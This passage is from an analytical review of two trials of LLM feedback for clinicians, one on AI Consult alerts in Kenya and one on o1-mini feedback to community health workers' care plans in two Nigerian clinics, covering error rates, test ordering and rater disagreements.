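Responding to alerts also takes time. In the 2025 study, the median time with a patient was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. With one treatment error prevented in every 14 visits, that is roughly 48 minutes of clinicians' time per error prevented. The trial found almost no difference in consultation time, perhaps because clinicians had become faster at dealing with the alerts or were giving them less attention.

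Neither study lasted long enough to show whether alert fatigue sets in. With coaching, unresolved alerts became less common over seven weeks, the opposite of what fatigue would produce. But among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate rose again towards the end. A hospital that copied the software without the coaching might see more of these increases. It could raise the threshold for red alerts, but it would then interrupt fewer clinicians who were making real mistakes. Even in visits that ended in yellow, raters found a treatment error more than half the time.

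### Whether alerts replace self-monitoring

Automatic alerts can help when self-monitoring fails. The clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis may have felt no doubt, and with the first version of AI Consult she might never have clicked the button. She also recorded her diagnosis before receiving the software's advice, so she could compare the two.

Korom and colleagues argue that the alerts also taught clinicians to avoid mistakes. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI Consult, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. The decline also appeared in checks of the patient's history alone, so earlier alerts improving later decisions in the same visit cannot fully explain it.

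Clinicians clearly learned something, but it may have been how to avoid alerts rather than how to give better care. For vital signs, the difference hardly matters, because a clinician who learns to measure them every time has improved her care. For a diagnosis, she might learn which phrases prevent an alert without reasoning any better. The study also measured clinicians only while the alerts were on, so it can't show whether they would keep their new habits without the alerts.

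The greater risk may be that clinicians take a green tick as a reason to stop checking. That would be a mistake, because the raters found a diagnostic error in about a fifth of visits that ended in green for diagnosis, and a treatment error in a third of those that ended in green for treatment.

The software can also repeat the clinician's error, because its only input is what she has written, and a green tick would then falsely confirm the error. Clinicians' wrong suggestions easily swayed GPT-4o in experiments by Lopez and colleagues, but AI Consult instructs the model to look for mistakes, which might make it harder to sway.

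Alerts therefore support self-monitoring only if clinicians keep checking records that trigger none. Neither study measured whether they did. Penda can already run the software silently, so it could hide the alerts from clinicians who are used to them and see whether their records trigger more red alerts than before. Physicians would also need to rate those records for errors that the software misses.

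## AI feedback on care plans in two Nigerian clinics

The physicians who rated the Kenyan records saw only what clinicians had written, so AI Consult may have improved the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested similar feedback at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where the physicians who judged the care plans had also examined the patients.

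The plans came from community health extension workers, who train for three years in prevention, basic treatment and referral. In understaffed public clinics, they may be the only staff a patient sees.

### Two plans for every patient

Each visit followed the same steps:

1. The worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a provisional diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A prescription could depend on a test result.
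2. The record system sent the worker's note to an LLM, with instructions to give brief feedback as a supervising physician would.
3. The worker revised the plan or left it as it was.
4. A physician examined the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient.
5. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them.
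6. Once the results were in, the physician rated the worker's two plans in random order, without knowing which was which.

This study used the AI-as-second-opinion workflow from the vignette trial with real patients. It covered 660 visits between January and May 2025, with 21 workers and eight physicians. For the first 169 patients, a software error meant that physicians always saw the first plan before the revised one. Abaluck and colleagues therefore used the physicians' ratings only for the other 491, of whom about 450 are in the main analysis. Academic physicians later reviewed the notes of 59 patients.

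Comparing two plans for the same patient controls for differences between patients but, as in the vignette trial, doesn't separate the LLM's effect from the effect of a second look. The comparison could also understate the LLM's benefit, because workers who learned from earlier feedback may have written better first plans.

For ethical reasons, nobody carried out the workers' plans, so the study could not measure patients' health outcomes. The workers knew this, and may have been more careful or less invested than usual. They also said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. The trial's registration, Abaluck's *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2025), identifies the LLM as a September 2024 version of o1-mini. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models available when the paper appeared in 2026.

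### What the workers changed

After the feedback, workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the feedback had helped them provide better care, and they reported an LLM error in only 0.5%. Reporting an error meant writing an explanation, which may have discouraged them from doing so. When they left the study, 10 of 18 workers agreed that the LLM sometimes made errors.

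Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each recommended change would bring the worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's. The LLM recommended 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plans closer, 35% would have moved them further apart, and the rest had no clear effect. The table gives the share of recommendations that workers followed, calculated from the paper's averages.

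| Subject of the recommendation | Share that moved closer to the physician | Followed, if closer | Followed, if further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 50% | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 40% | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 57% | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 63% | 24% | 23% |
| All | 53% | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the workers barely distinguished between the two kinds of recommendation. They did better on prescriptions, where the figures correspond roughly to a RAIR of 0.52 and an RSR of 0.65 if we treat the physician's plan as correct. The sum, 1.17, is the same as for the novices in the lung-scan experiment. The workers did little better than chance on laboratory tests.

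These figures depend on GPT-5's reading of the feedback. In a preliminary analysis, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) counted 2.8 recommended changes per patient instead of 3.8, so the method of counting affects the result.

### How physicians who saw the patients rated the plans

On-site physicians found at least one treatment error in 64% of the first plans. The rate was 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans (95% confidence interval for the change, roughly −4 to +2). In Kenya, raters who read only the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. A 13% reduction here would be about eight percentage points, well outside the interval, though the tools and rating methods differed.

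After revision, the share of plans that lacked a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that lacked a necessary care instruction fell by 2.2 points from 41%. The share with a missing diagnosis stayed at 43%. The revised plans also included more tests that the physicians considered useless, about ten per 100 patients instead of eight.

Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the LLM may mainly help the few patients whose first plans contain a serious error. The evidence for this is weak. In the text, they report a marginally significant drop of 1.1 points in severe errors, but the corresponding table shows a drop of 0.9 points that is not significant.

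Imperfect blinding probably does not explain the small effects. Physicians who guessed which plan had been revised were right 58% of the time, and they tended to rate a plan higher if they thought the worker had used AI. This tendency would, if anything, have made the LLM look better.

### Malaria, from the first plan to the test result

The laboratory tests provide a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. The table shows how many tests each plan included, counting only tests for which the patient was eligible.

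| | First plan | Revised plan | On-site physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria tests | 364 | 334 | 147 |
| Tests for the 15 patients with malaria | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Anaemia tests | 48 | 75 | 22 |
| Tests for the 49 patients with anaemia | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Urine tests | 31 | 46 | 15 |
| Tests for the 15 patients with a urinary infection | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Workers initially planned a malaria test for more than half of the patients, although the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. The LLM was instructed to recommend a test only if nothing else explained the fever, and treatment only if the test was positive. After the feedback, workers planned 30 fewer tests. This net reduction consisted of 22 patients with a negative result or no symptoms, seven with no result, and one with malaria.

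In the case of the patient with malaria, good advice led to a bad revision. The LLM advised the worker to "ensure the malaria RDT test is positive" before starting treatment (an RDT is a rapid diagnostic test). The worker instead removed the test and kept the malaria medicine. Under the study's testing measure, the revised plan counted as missing a case of malaria, even though the patient would still have received medicine for it. The mistake would have been more obvious if the patient had not had malaria, because the treatment would have been unnecessary.

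The drop in unnecessary malaria tests came mostly from the first month. The share of patients who had an unnecessary test fell by 3.8 percentage points across the whole study, but by only 1.4 points among those who came after the software error was fixed, which was not statistically significant. Abaluck and colleagues call the results for the later patients qualitatively unchanged, which is too generous for the malaria test result.

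They also describe the physicians as more efficient than the workers, because the physicians ordered far fewer tests and missed malaria in almost the same proportion of patients. That proportion is small for everyone because few patients had malaria. Of the 15 who did, the physicians ordered no test for six, and the workers' first plans omitted it for two. These numbers are small, but they show the risk of treating the physician's plan as the right answer. An LLM that made the workers test exactly as the physicians did would have led them to order far fewer tests but miss four more cases. In their analysis plan, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the on-site physicians had the best information about the patient but could also make mistakes.

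The LLM led workers to add 27 anaemia tests, but only one was for a patient who had anaemia. Of all patients screened, 11% had anaemia, so the LLM seems to have been poor at identifying who needed the test. The 15 additional urine tests also found one infection, which may still be worthwhile, since each test costs about 50 US cents.

More tests matter only if they lead to better treatment. For these three conditions, the first plans had the wrong treatment, or none when it was needed, in 7.4% of cases. The rate was 0.4 percentage points lower in the revised plans, which was not a significant difference.

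### Why the academic reviewers saw more improvement

Two academic physicians from a panel of three reviewed each of the 59 selected patients. They saw a clear improvement where the on-site physicians did not.

| | Academic reviewers, first plan | Change after feedback | On-site physicians, first plan | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | −15.8 points | 93% | −3.6 points |
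| Short-term harm | 50% | −12.5 points | 90% | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8.4 points | 47% | −6.5 points |

All three changes were significant for the academic reviewers, but none was for the on-site physicians. With only 59 patients, some of this difference between the two groups of raters could be due to chance. The researchers selected patients whose first plan the on-site physician rated as very harmful, or whose two plans received very different ratings, so the academic reviewers' results do not apply to all 660.

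When Abaluck and colleagues read the cases, the disagreement seemed to come mainly from cases of uncontrolled high blood pressure. In their sample of the LLM's feedback, the worker had planned to prescribe naproxen to a woman with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The LLM recommended measuring her blood pressure again and, if it was still high, treating it before giving her naproxen, which can raise it further.

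A reviewer reading the notes would see a high blood pressure reading with no treatment plan as an obvious omission, and a revision that adds treatment as an obvious improvement. But the patient came in for leg pain, and her physician may doubt that she wants blood pressure treatment or would continue it for years. The physician can also repeat the measurement, whereas the reviewer has only the recorded number.

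The academic reviewers, however, had the on-site physicians' notes and the test results as well as the workers' notes, and they found serious errors in the physicians' care for only two patients. So they mostly accepted the physicians' plans but disagreed with the physicians about how much harm the workers' plans would do. The reviewers' extra training may have made them more aware of the long-term risks.

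The disagreement is partly about priorities. The LLM's instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease, so the academic reviewers gave the most credit for advice that the instructions discouraged. The laboratory tests cannot show who was right because they covered only three other conditions. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients for years and see whether the advice reduced blood pressure and strokes.

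In the World Bank's version of the paper, the researchers conclude that LLM support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. This conclusion is reasonable if the on-site physicians' ratings and the laboratory results are the better guide. A health ministry more concerned about strokes than unnecessary malaria tests could reasonably give the academic reviewers more weight. It would also want the study repeated with a newer model.

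### Feedback based on an incomplete note

The LLM's only information about each patient came from the worker's note. If a worker had not asked about a symptom, or had not written down the answer, the LLM could not take it into account. It also could not tell whether a patient looked seriously ill or whether a blood pressure reading was wrong.

To test how much this mattered, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the history and examination in each worker's note with the physician's version, kept the worker's diagnosis and plan, and generated the feedback again. Test recommendations improved. Those that would have moved the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that would have moved it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Prescription recommendations hardly changed, and the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan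 further from the physician's.

Better information therefore solved only a small part of the problem. The experiment may understate the value of better information, because the physicians' notes were probably incomplete too. The new notes also kept the worker's diagnosis, and Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's wrong diagnosis can sway an LLM.

A worker deciding whether to accept a recommendation can ask what it depends on. If the LLM recommends an anaemia test, the worker may have information about the patient's symptoms that the LLM lacks, and should consider whether it supports the test. If the LLM recommends checking something, such as blood pressure, the worker can check it and then judge the rest of the advice. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes such a case in Kenya, where an alert about a baby's fast heart rate prompted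 a clinical officer to listen to his heart. She heard signs of a congenital defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

The Nigerian workers tended to do the opposite. They followed 45% of the recommendations about tests, although more than half of those recommendations would have moved their plans further from the physician's. They followed only 22% of the recommendations about the history and examination, which were usually more helpful. They may have had little reason to examine a patient again when a physician was about to do so. Some may also have checked, found nothing new and left the note unchanged, which GPT-5 would probably have counted as ignoring the advice.
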